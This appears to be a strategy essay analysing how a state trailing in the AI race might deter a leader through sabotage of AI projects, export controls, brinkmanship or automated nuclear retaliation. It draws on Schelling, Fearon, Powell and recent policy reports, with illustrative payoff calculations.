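Mistakes also weaken the threat itself. Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that the trailing power's intelligence services flag 80% of the real bids and 10% of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 ordinary projects, so about 70% of their alarms would be false.

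If the trailing power sabotaged every project it flagged, a leader that stayed within the limits would still face a 10% chance of an attack. It would have a reason to comply only because a real bid would raise that chance to 80%. With poorer intelligence, the trailing power might flag 40% of harmless projects and 40% of real bids, and complying would then not lower the leader's risk. The leader can therefore rely on an assurance that harmless projects will be spared only to the extent that the trailing power can recognize them.

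### Agreeing on a line

Full automation of AI research is an easy line to describe, but a state that waits for it may have very little time left to act. Abecassis thinks a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, which would leave plenty of time for disruption. If those projections proved wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

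The leader could also approach the line gradually, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI systems would take over a little more of the research each month, and no single month's change would justify an attack. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fits this pattern, since METR's assessment identifies no point at which a rival should have acted.

A developer also can't easily stay away from the line while improving its products. MIRI points out that a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A rule against dangerous capabilities would then have to cover much of the frontier, including work done for ordinary commercial reasons.

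Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, a line is less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into a gap the rival can't close.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. No rival has tested this threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also restrain them without defining the word. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they expect continuing talks to make the limits clearer. If talks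 fail, the rival would learn from a first, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because both countries would notice a blackout immediately, whereas no such obvious moment marks the automation of research. This ambiguity may keep a cautious state well away from the line, but a bolder state could use it to advance in small steps. Most of the land grabs Altman recorded occurred where borders were ambiguous, which suggests that states do exploit ambiguity.

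MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can monitor buildings and factories more easily than algorithms. But the United States already has the largest data centers, so a strict limit on their size would require it to give up something it has. That would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence for the reasons Schelling gave.

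### Causing a delay that lasts

Developers can recover from most interference with a model's training because they watch its performance closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Damage to hardware lasts longer, but large computing systems contain different kinds of equipment under different operators, who can shut down machines once they notice an attack. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

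In war games about advanced AI, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects. In the games Abecassis had seen so far, espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes slowed AI development but did not stop it. He acknowledged that this was a small sample, and the players' beliefs about sabotage influence such games.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about the physical side. The largest data centers produce so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground, and the supply chain for the best AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They think fixing all these weaknesses would take enough time and effort to make a developer much less competitive.

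*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how much military strikes would achieve. It varies the share of a country's computing power that the strikes destroy, whether they also hit the supply chain, and whether they continue after the first attack. It also considers whether the victim then gives its surviving computers to its leading project. For example, if that project used a quarter of the country's computing power before the strikes, and the strikes destroyed half of the total, the government could double the project's computing power by giving it everything that survived, leaving none for anyone else in the country.

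Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. A leader that gives up its project in response to a threat loses roughly what it would lose if it refused and was attacked, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the leader and abandoning it is worth zero. If sabotage only brings the leader back to zero, continuing is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If successful sabotage also causes a loss of 20 through wasted investment and other damage, the threat deters the leader once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 83%. With a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 50%.

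The trailing power could raise that cost by threatening other targets, which MIRI expects it would have to do. The threat would then rely on punishment as well as denial, and the risk of war would be much higher.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the leader altogether. A leader that expected sabotage might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and would have to spend some of its resources on defense. Suppose the leader in the example can choose a slower method that is worth 70 and that its rival will leave alone, while the riskier method is still worth 100 if it succeeds and −20 if sabotage stops it. The leader will prefer the slower method if the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%, because it can comply and still get 70.

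This standard is much easier to meet, so a limited demand is more promising than a demand to stop. But the result depends on whether the leader believes the slower method is safe from attack. A trailing power that objects to the leader's superiority itself, and not just to how the leader pursues it, has little reason to leave the slower project alone.

### The will to attack

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments would have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands don't need much foresight, because their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the stakes as American ones.

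Even after the trailing power has prepared to attack, its head of government would still have to approve open attacks on a nuclear-armed country, perhaps on uncertain intelligence and before the leading power had harmed anyone. Each step of escalation is more dangerous than the last, so the leading power might tolerate covert sabotage and bet that its rival would go no further. Which country is more willing to run such risks is a separate question.

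Critics have also questioned whether the threat is legitimate, and Rehman and his colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words instead to the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence. They say a rival could consider that pursuit an act of war, and they regard sabotage as self-defense. They concede that few people see it this way yet, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until then, a state that attacked first would probably have to explain itself to allies and trading partners who had seen only a peaceful research project.

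Their analogy for preemption is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. It shows that states sometimes attack a technology before it is ready, but in that case the attacker was by far the stronger country and the target had no nuclear weapons. A trailing power that attacked the United States would have neither advantage.

A saboteur's capabilities can also be hard to show. If China revealed how it could disrupt an American project, the developer could fix the weakness. But without those details, the developer might not believe the threat. A hidden capability, like a secret bet in Schelling's account of bargaining, doesn't affect the other side's expectations. China could carry out a small demonstration, but that would use up some of its access and risk retaliation.

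Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim may not be able to identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unimportant because MAIM doesn't require retaliation, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is responsible. Anonymous sabotage does still burden a project, but a leader that can't tell whether a failure was sabotage, or who caused it, also can't tell what it is supposed to stop doing. The sabotage may therefore slow the project without persuading the leader to change course.

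### Data centers in the war with Iran

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that a state would treat commercial data centers as military targets, and that a country far behind in AI can reach facilities owned by the leading power's companies.

Iran's attacks are weaker evidence about what China would do. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the attacks did not start a war, and the buildings were in third countries. A peacetime attack on American soil would be a much larger step. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

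That protection could encourage dangerous concentration. The institute warns that if a large share of economic activity comes to depend on a few dozen huge sites, military planners will have to consider how to defend them against sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. Each site would be a more valuable target, and losing several would be harder to make up for.

Investors are putting money into very large data centers in Saudi Arabia and Oman, despite the danger in the region. If American companies move important work there, a rival will be able to damage it without attacking American territory. This would give the trailing power an option between a cyberattack and a strike on Tennessee, although the United States might not see the difference that way.

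### What happens when the leader improves its defenses

A leader's obvious response to the threat of sabotage is to protect its projects better. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's coauthors, warn that if defenses rule out covert sabotage, only military threats are left.

As before, resisting is better than accepting if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by its chance of success, is larger than its expected cost. Suppose covert sabotage costs 5 and has a 40% chance of working against weak security, but only 5% against strong security. A military attack costs 60 and has a 50% chance of working. The table gives the expected net gain from each option compared with acceptance.

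| Loss from accepting the advance | Covert sabotage, weak security | Covert sabotage, strong security | Military attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −2.5 | −35 |
| 200 | 75 | 5 | 40 |

When security is weak, the trailing power prefers covert sabotage in both rows. When security is strong, it accepts the smaller loss but responds to the loss of 200 with a military attack. Improving the leader's defenses can therefore prevent many minor confrontations but make the most serious one more violent.

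This is why MAIM calls for states to avoid protecting their projects too heavily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that heavy protection would be expensive, and that a state that chose it while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' suspicions. But a company also needs good security against thieves. A leader can hardly leave its systems open to Chinese saboteurs while keeping Chinese spies away from its model weights, and theft could erase its entire lead. An American promise to stay vulnerable would be hard to keep for that reason alone.

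### Why the threat suits the side that is behind

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes the mindset in which a state would attack AI infrastructure, using China as its example. It says that China is set to lose the race by most measures because the United States has access to much more computing power. A state in that position has less reason to protect the race as it is.

Suppose an undisturbed race would be worth 60 to the leader and −40 to the trailing power. If each side crippled the other's program, both would end up with −10. Mutual sabotage would leave the leader 70 worse off than the race would, and the trailing power 30 better off. The leader can't deter such a rival just by threatening to sabotage it in return. It would have to threaten something the rival values more than its AI program.

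A general halt may also be easier for China to bear because AGI is less central to its AI efforts. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. A country that mainly wants useful applications can do without the most advanced models for longer. It would lose much more if the sabotage spread to the data centers that run those applications.

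The same report gives a reason to doubt that China would be desperate enough to attack. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence without unacceptable sacrifices. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would expect to lose less by accepting an American AGI and would have less reason to sabotage it.

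Sabotage helps the trailing power gain on the leader only if its attacks do more damage than the leader's response, or if both programs effectively stop. If each country destroyed half of the other's computing power, the United States would keep the same proportional advantage.

The leader can threaten sabotage too, since under MAIM each government both threatens sabotage and faces it. The leader has strong cyber forces, and its rival also depends on large data centers. But the leader has less need to attack, because staying ahead is a good alternative. Its threat becomes more believable if it fears it is about to fall behind.

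### What the CNAS report recommends to Washington

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes treats the United States as a hypothetical "laggard state" that could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses military strikes on data centers, which risk a general war.

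CNAS recommends only that the government run an exercise to explore when and how it might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could well lead officials to decide against intervening. The Star put one of the options, military strikes, in its headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Collins (2026) went further, presenting bombing as Stokes's advice in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

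The report also recommends that Washington develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, put AGI on the agenda of talks with China, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Washington would need the better tracking before it could make sensible threats. For a trailing power, theft has an advantage over sabotage because it can reduce the gap without destroying anything.

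China would also draw conclusions from a public exercise of this kind. If the United States rehearsed attacks on Chinese AI projects, China could take the rehearsal as evidence that the American threat was serious, or as a reason to protect its data centers and prepare attacks of its own. American officials could not control these conclusions, even if they held the exercise only to learn from it.

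### Mineral exports as an alternative

China can put pressure on the American AI industry without sabotaging anything. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It also produces most of the world's gallium, which goes into some specialized semiconductors.

In October 2025, China announced export controls that covered even some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the new controls, initially for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

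China got a concession in this case without physically harming anyone, and a threat to withhold minerals is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data center. The government can issue or refuse licenses a few at a time, and everyone can see what it is doing. It can also promise more convincingly to reverse the action if the other side complies, because restoring a supply of minerals is easier than restoring a destroyed data center.

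Limits on mineral exports also hurt manufacturers in many countries outside the dispute, and Chinese exporters lose sales. Each use of the threat encourages buyers to stockpile, open mines and build refineries elsewhere, so the threat may be less effective the next time.

Mineral embargoes are also slow. A shortage can reduce the number of chips that companies install next year, but the chips they already have will keep running, and researchers can continue to improve the software. China could use minerals to bargain over export controls or the pace of American construction, but an embargo would probably come too late to stop recursive self-improvement that was already underway and might take only months.

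## Willingness to escalate: who will accept more risk of war

A trailing power that cannot stop the leader through sabotage or embargoes can still raise the risk of war. Strategists call this brinkmanship. One side makes a crisis more dangerous for both and waits for the other to decide that the prize isn't worth the danger. A state that would lose a conventional war can do this if its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and it can win the standoff if it will accept more risk than its rival.

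### Threats that leave something to chance

If China threatened to launch nuclear missiles unless the United States shut down a data center, American officials would have good reason to doubt it. The United States would retaliate, so carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. Chinese officials would have the same reason to doubt such a threat from an American president.

Schelling proposed a way around it, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes steps that could lead to war through a false alarm, a misread maneuver or an officer's panic, rather than saying that it will choose war. Even its own government can't be sure that these steps won't lead to war.

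In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says they will both die unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. This can work because driving fast makes death possible but not certain. If the car were safe below sixty and sure to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver also remains in danger until the hitchhiker complies.

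To create this kind of risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events will stay under control, such as sending more troops, widening the area of conflict or bringing in a new weapon. An announcement isn't enough. Schelling remarked that it is no use telling an enemy that one was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Strategists had described the American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would set off a general war. Schelling instead pictured a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of war rising as the attacker crossed more of them.

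A threat that only raises the risk of war can stay credible even if the rival defies it and no war follows. A state that promises certain war and then does nothing has shown that it was bluffing. But if a state only made war more likely, its rival learns very little when no war comes, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

Schelling thought the side in danger of losing a limited war had the most reason to create a shared risk, since it could not get what it wanted by fighting within the limits. The same should be true of a side losing a technological race. For example, after an American company handed all its research over to AI systems, China might put its nuclear forces on alert until Washington agreed to talk.

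### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose a side that stands firm will either win or suffer a disaster, and let *r* be the chance of disaster. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *r*) × win + *r* × disaster on average, while yielding has a certain payoff. Standing firm is better if

*r* < (win − yield) / (win − disaster)

The right-hand side of the formula is a power's critical risk, the highest risk of disaster it will accept rather than back down. This is a measure of its resolve. The table applies the formula to a leader and to two trailing powers that differ only in what they expect from defeat.

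| Side | Win | Yield | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 4 | −100 | 5.5% |
| Trailing power that expects ruin | 8 | −40 | −100 | 44% |
| Trailing power that expects a bearable loss | 8 | 2 | −100 | 5.6% |

The calculation is 6 divided by 110 for the leader and 48 divided by 108 for the trailing power that expects ruin. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but the comparison shows that a trailing power's advantage comes from believing that defeat would be ruinous. Both trailing powers in the table have the same weapons and would gain the same from winning. The one that expects ruin will accept eight times as much risk as the other, which has almost no more resolve than the leader.

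The leader may hold a similar belief. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An American government that took this literally would value yielding at less than 4. At −40, its critical risk would be 45%, about the same as the desperate trailing power's. Neither side would then have much of an advantage, and a crisis could become extremely dangerous before either gave way.

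Risk also builds up over time. If each week of a confrontation carries a 2% chance of war, the total risk over three weeks is 5.9%, so the leader in the table would not enter a confrontation that it expected to last that long. The trailing power that expects ruin would hold out for 29 weeks. But risk that a government has already survived no longer counts in its next decision. A leader that gets through two weeks and thinks its rival is about to yield may stay for two more, and then another two, and so can run a much larger total risk than it would have accepted at the start.

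The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of brinkmanship in the late 1980s. In them, two sides take turns choosing whether to quit or raise the risk of disaster. If each knows how much risk the other will accept, the less resolute side gives up at once or never starts the crisis. If they don't know, both may keep raising the risk, and the more resolute side can quit first because it overestimates its opponent's resolve.

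With AI, each government would be guessing what the other expects from a technology that does not yet exist, so a crisis is more likely to resemble Powell's second case than his first.

### The balance of stakes and the balance of power

In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon describes how nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict. Before nuclear weapons, conflicts were like wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decided the outcome. Between nuclear powers they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more about the outcome can keep bidding, so what each side has at stake becomes at least as important as how strong it is.

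His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States. The United States also has thousands more nuclear warheads. Yet it can't safely invade, and its superiority hasn't noticeably helped it make the Kim regime give up its nuclear program. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him.

China is far stronger than North Korea, so it should be at least as hard to coerce on a matter of survival. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. It might still let that country take territory the other side does not consider vital.

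This reasoning favors the trailing power most when it faces a sudden and obvious threat to something vital. It applies less to salami slicing, because a leader that advanced in small steps could end up far ahead without taking any single step that its rival would risk war to stop.

Military strength can still matter because it affects the contest before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. In Powell's 2015 model, bringing more forces into a limited conflict makes a state more likely to win if the conflict stays limited, but also makes escalation to nuclear war more likely. A leading power with AI-enabled forces would face this tradeoff each time it considered using them against China.

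### What past nuclear crises show

Statistical studies disagree about whether the stronger nuclear power usually wins. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that strength affects the outcome because it affects resolve. A nuclear war would be terrible for both sides, but the side with the superior arsenal can expect to suffer less, so it will run more risk. In his data on 52 nuclear crisis dyads (pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in a crisis), states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces and for which states get into nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that the stakes affect the outcome.

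Under the critical-risk formula, if nuclear superiority cut the leader's loss from war from 100 to 50, its critical risk would rise from 5.5% to 10%. That would exceed the critical risk of the trailing power that expects a bearable loss. To match the one that expects ruin, the leader would have to cut its loss from war to about 3.5, avoiding almost all of the damage.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found by contrast that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something, and the result held after they accounted for possible selection effects. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquering territory, and that using them to punish an opponent would badly damage the user's own interests. They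 allow that the weapons may still help to deter.

Kroenig compares nuclear powers that have larger and smaller arsenals, and in his study a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states without them, and look only at demands to change the status quo. Superiority could therefore help a state keep what it has in a crisis without helping it extract concessions.

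The evidence is also thin, since fifty-two dyads is a small sample and one crisis can contribute more than one dyad. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crises. It says the findings differ because nuclear crises don't all follow the same logic, which makes results sensitive to the choice of cases, the statistical model and how researchers classify outcomes. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, returns to Kroenig's question of whether a larger arsenal gives a state more resolve. Its title emphasizes whether an arsenal can survive.

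None of these studies is about AI, and a lead in AI is not the same as a lead in warheads. Kroenig's finding would apply to an AI leader only if AI reduced the damage the leader expected from a nuclear war. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, China would struggle to use nuclear threats to make the United States shut down a project already underway. A threat meant to prevent a further step, such as aiming AI-guided weapons at Chinese submarines, would be closer to deterrence and more likely to work. The United States would also struggle to use nuclear threats to make China accept demands such as inspections of its data centers.

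### Could advanced AI void a nuclear deterrent?

All of this assumes that the trailing power can still retaliate after an attack. If the leader's AI took away that ability, the trailing power could not threaten a disaster, and its willingness to escalate would matter much less. To do that, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and Fearon considers both unlikely.

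A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the whole attack would succeed only 37% of the time. An attacker could improve those odds with backups but could not measure the improved odds. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could give a president much confidence in success.

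A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would probably disrupt it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using randomized codes on paper.

Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the objects a defender has to track. If missiles stopped working, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already trying to get around missile defense with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces could not reach them.

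Some of Fearon's opponents, including Rendall and colleagues, object to how he handles the uncertainty rather than claim that AI will make a disarming strike possible. He doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, and they answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's work on the powers of a superintelligence. They suggest that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

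That is a fair warning against certainty, but not a reason to expect success. Several of Fearon's obstacles would also remain however intelligent the attacker's AI was. Better reasoning would not let anyone test a one-time attack on hundreds of targets or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private.

His argument is weaker on timing. Countermeasures take time to build, and he acknowledges that their speed and effectiveness would depend on political and organizational circumstances. A leader whose AI was rapidly improving its sensors and weapons might get ahead of a rival that was still building submarines. But the leader would also need time to manufacture the new equipment and train its forces to use it. How long a deterrent lasts may therefore depend on which side can turn ideas into working hardware faster.

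Beliefs about the technology matter here as much as the technology itself. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection, warn that a state might attack because it fears losing its deterrent. Mueller stresses that this could happen even if a disarming strike is technically impossible.

A partial loss of the trailing power's deterrent could raise both sides' resolve. Suppose AI lets the leader halve its expected loss from a nuclear war, raising its critical risk from 5.5% to 10%. Suppose the same progress also convinces the trailing power that yielding would now be ruinous. If its payoff from yielding drops from 2 to −40, its critical risk rises from 5.6% to 44%. The leader would then expect to suffer less in a war but be much more likely to lose a contest in risk-taking, at least until its capabilities improve enough to make retaliation nearly harmless.

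Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. The trailing power's countermeasures could also create new dangers. For instance, if it protected its missiles from electronic interference by programming them before launch and cutting off later contact, nobody could call them back.

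### How a state shows that it will take risks

Any trailing power has reason to tell its rival that defeat would ruin it, whether or not this is true, so such statements alone prove little. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

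Governments have used versions of these methods with nuclear weapons. They can put forces on high alert, which increases the risk of an accident. They can also let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons in some circumstances, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did. Both steps take some of the decision away from a head of government who might prefer to back down.

Such steps can also show the leader what kind of trailing power it faces, which a speech could not do. Suppose a step creates a 10% risk of war. A trailing power that could bear defeat would not take it, even if it were sure to win if war did not break out, because it would accept a risk of at most 5.6%. A trailing power that expects defeat to ruin it would take the step.

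But the step is convincing only because it is dangerous, and one time in ten it would lead to war. A trailing power might also try to fake it, for example by conspicuously moving missile launchers while keeping the warheads locked away. American intelligence would then have to judge how dangerous the movements were. If it mistook a real alert for a fake one, neither side would try to end the crisis as quickly as it should.

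A leader who makes a clear public threat and doesn't carry it out may lose support at home. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) cites survey experiments in which the American public punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. An explicit threat should therefore be harder for a leader to back down from. This may be less true for Chinese leaders, since they don't face competitive elections.

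### Automated retaliation

A government can go further and let a machine make part of the decision. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system often known as the "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, using radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

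The system was only semi-automatic, because that official still had to act. Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it wasn't much use as a public threat, but it could make retaliation more likely after a strike that killed the country's leaders. A trailing power that feared AI-assisted attacks on its command system would have a similar reason to want such a system. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have recently given assurances about keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, but they doubt that every nuclear power would comply. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

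Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether automation would also make a threat more persuasive. The irrationality of a nuclear launch won't stop a computer unless someone has programmed it to take that into account, so handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken.

The researchers tested the idea with preregistered experiments on British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help. They randomly varied whether the warning was ambiguous, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

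Participants thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons, and were more willing to back down themselves, when threats were explicit rather than ambiguous. The evidence for automation was weaker. All three samples provided some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than other explicit threats, but the results were inconsistent.

The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with an ambiguous warning, an automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. A trailing power that used such a threat could therefore drive the leader to arm faster. A hypothetical question about Estonia can't show how a president would behave with millions of lives at risk.

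Accidents are the strongest argument against automation. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass the warning on. An automated system might have treated the warning as real, and so might an officer who had learned to trust the machine.

Data can mislead a system too. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their fears, which biased its results. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. Modern AI could process far more information, but it would have very little real data on nuclear war to learn from.

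An enemy could also tamper with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A trailing power that automated its forces to deter a technically superior rival would rely on software that the rival might be best able to break into.

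Automation is probably also a bigger threat than a trailing power needs. Schelling showed that the best threat of this kind barely exceeds the risk the opponent will accept, because a larger one is more dangerous but not much more persuasive. Against the leader in the table, the trailing power would need to create a risk of only about 6%.

Suppose a threat is one tenth as likely to trigger war by accident when the leader complies as it is to trigger war when the leader refuses. A threat of certain retaliation then carries a 10% risk of accidental war, while a threat with a 6% chance of retaliation carries a 0.6% risk. A trailing power that could live with defeat would be better off yielding than accepting the 10% risk. One that expected defeat to ruin it would accept that risk if it had no other choice, but would still prefer the smaller threat.

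A machine would also need a trigger it could recognize, such as a nuclear explosion detected by sensors. No sensor can detect that another country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. A trailing power could therefore automate its response to a nuclear strike much more easily than its response to a training run. Its leaders would still have to interpret uncertain intelligence and decide for themselves whether to escalate over AI progress.

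## Timing: threats that expire and commitments made at once

Leaders who face that decision may have to make it early. Sabotage works only while the rival's data centers are vulnerable, and a nuclear threat works only while the weapons would survive an attack. If the leading power's progress weakens both threats, the trailing power can threaten more this year than next year.

Suppose that within a year, American companies spread their work over more sites and use their own models to find and close security holes. If the chance that resistance would undo an advance falls from 50% to 10% as a result, China may no longer find it worthwhile to carry out a threat that it would have carried out before. The threat stops working once both sides know this.

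China would do best to trade its threat for a concession before the threat expires, for instance by agreeing not to attack in return for limits on American AI development. But the limits would have to hold after that, when the United States would have much less reason to respect them. If China expects the limits to lapse, it has to choose between carrying out the threat now and losing it.

### When a shift in power makes war tempting

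War is puzzling if states are rational, because it destroys things they could have divided between them. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons they may fight anyway. One is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. The other is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain it will want to break once it is stronger.

Suppose the stakes of the dispute are worth 1, the leader would win a war with probability 0.60, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. War is then worth 0.50 to the leader and 0.30 to the trailing power. These add up to 0.80, so peace leaves another 0.20 to share, and both sides prefer peace to war under any division that gives the leader between 0.50 and 0.70.

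Suppose advanced AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 0.95. The leader could then get 0.85 by fighting, so it won't settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves the trailing power at most 0.15. It can get 0.30 by fighting today, so it is tempted to attack.

In general, let *p₁* be the leader's chance of winning now and *p₂* its chance later, and let *c_L* and *c_T* be the costs of war to the leader and the trailing power. The trailing power compares two payoffs:

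- Attacking now: 1 − *p₁* − *c_T*
- The best later settlement that the leader would keep: 1 − (*p₂* − *c_L*)

Attacking is better if

*p₂* − *p₁* > *c_L* + *c_T*

so war becomes tempting when the expected shift in power exceeds both sides' costs of fighting. The trailing power's own cost makes an attack less attractive. The leader's cost matters because it determines how much the leader would later concede to avoid a war.

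| | War costs the trailing power 0.10 | War costs the trailing power 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking now | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Best later settlement | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gain from attacking | 0.15 | 0 |

The shift is 0.35 in both columns. The two sides' costs total 0.20 in the first column, so the condition holds. In the second, they total exactly 0.35, and the trailing power gains nothing by attacking.

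*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general form of this result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The simple version above leaves out anything the leader could hand over before the shift. This omission matters little if the shift takes months, but a slower shift would give the leader time to offer compensation and the trailing power time to catch up.

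Fearon's own condition includes only the declining state's cost of war, because in his model the rising state later demands as much as it can get without a fight. A leader that bargained this hard could provoke an attack over a much smaller shift. If its chance of winning were about to rise from 0.60 to just 0.70, it would later leave the trailing power 0.20, less than the 0.30 the trailing power would get by attacking now.

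Fearon points out that the declining state would have no need to attack if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept the rising state's increased demands. After the small shift, the leader could get 0.60 by fighting, so a trailing power with this commitment could hold out for up to 0.40, and would rather wait for that than attack for 0.30. After the large shift, it could hold out for only 0.15, so the commitment would not be enough to prevent an attack.

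The leader therefore has a reason to tolerate some of its rival's commitments. For example, a nuclear force that can survive an attack lets the trailing power resist later and makes it less anxious to act now.

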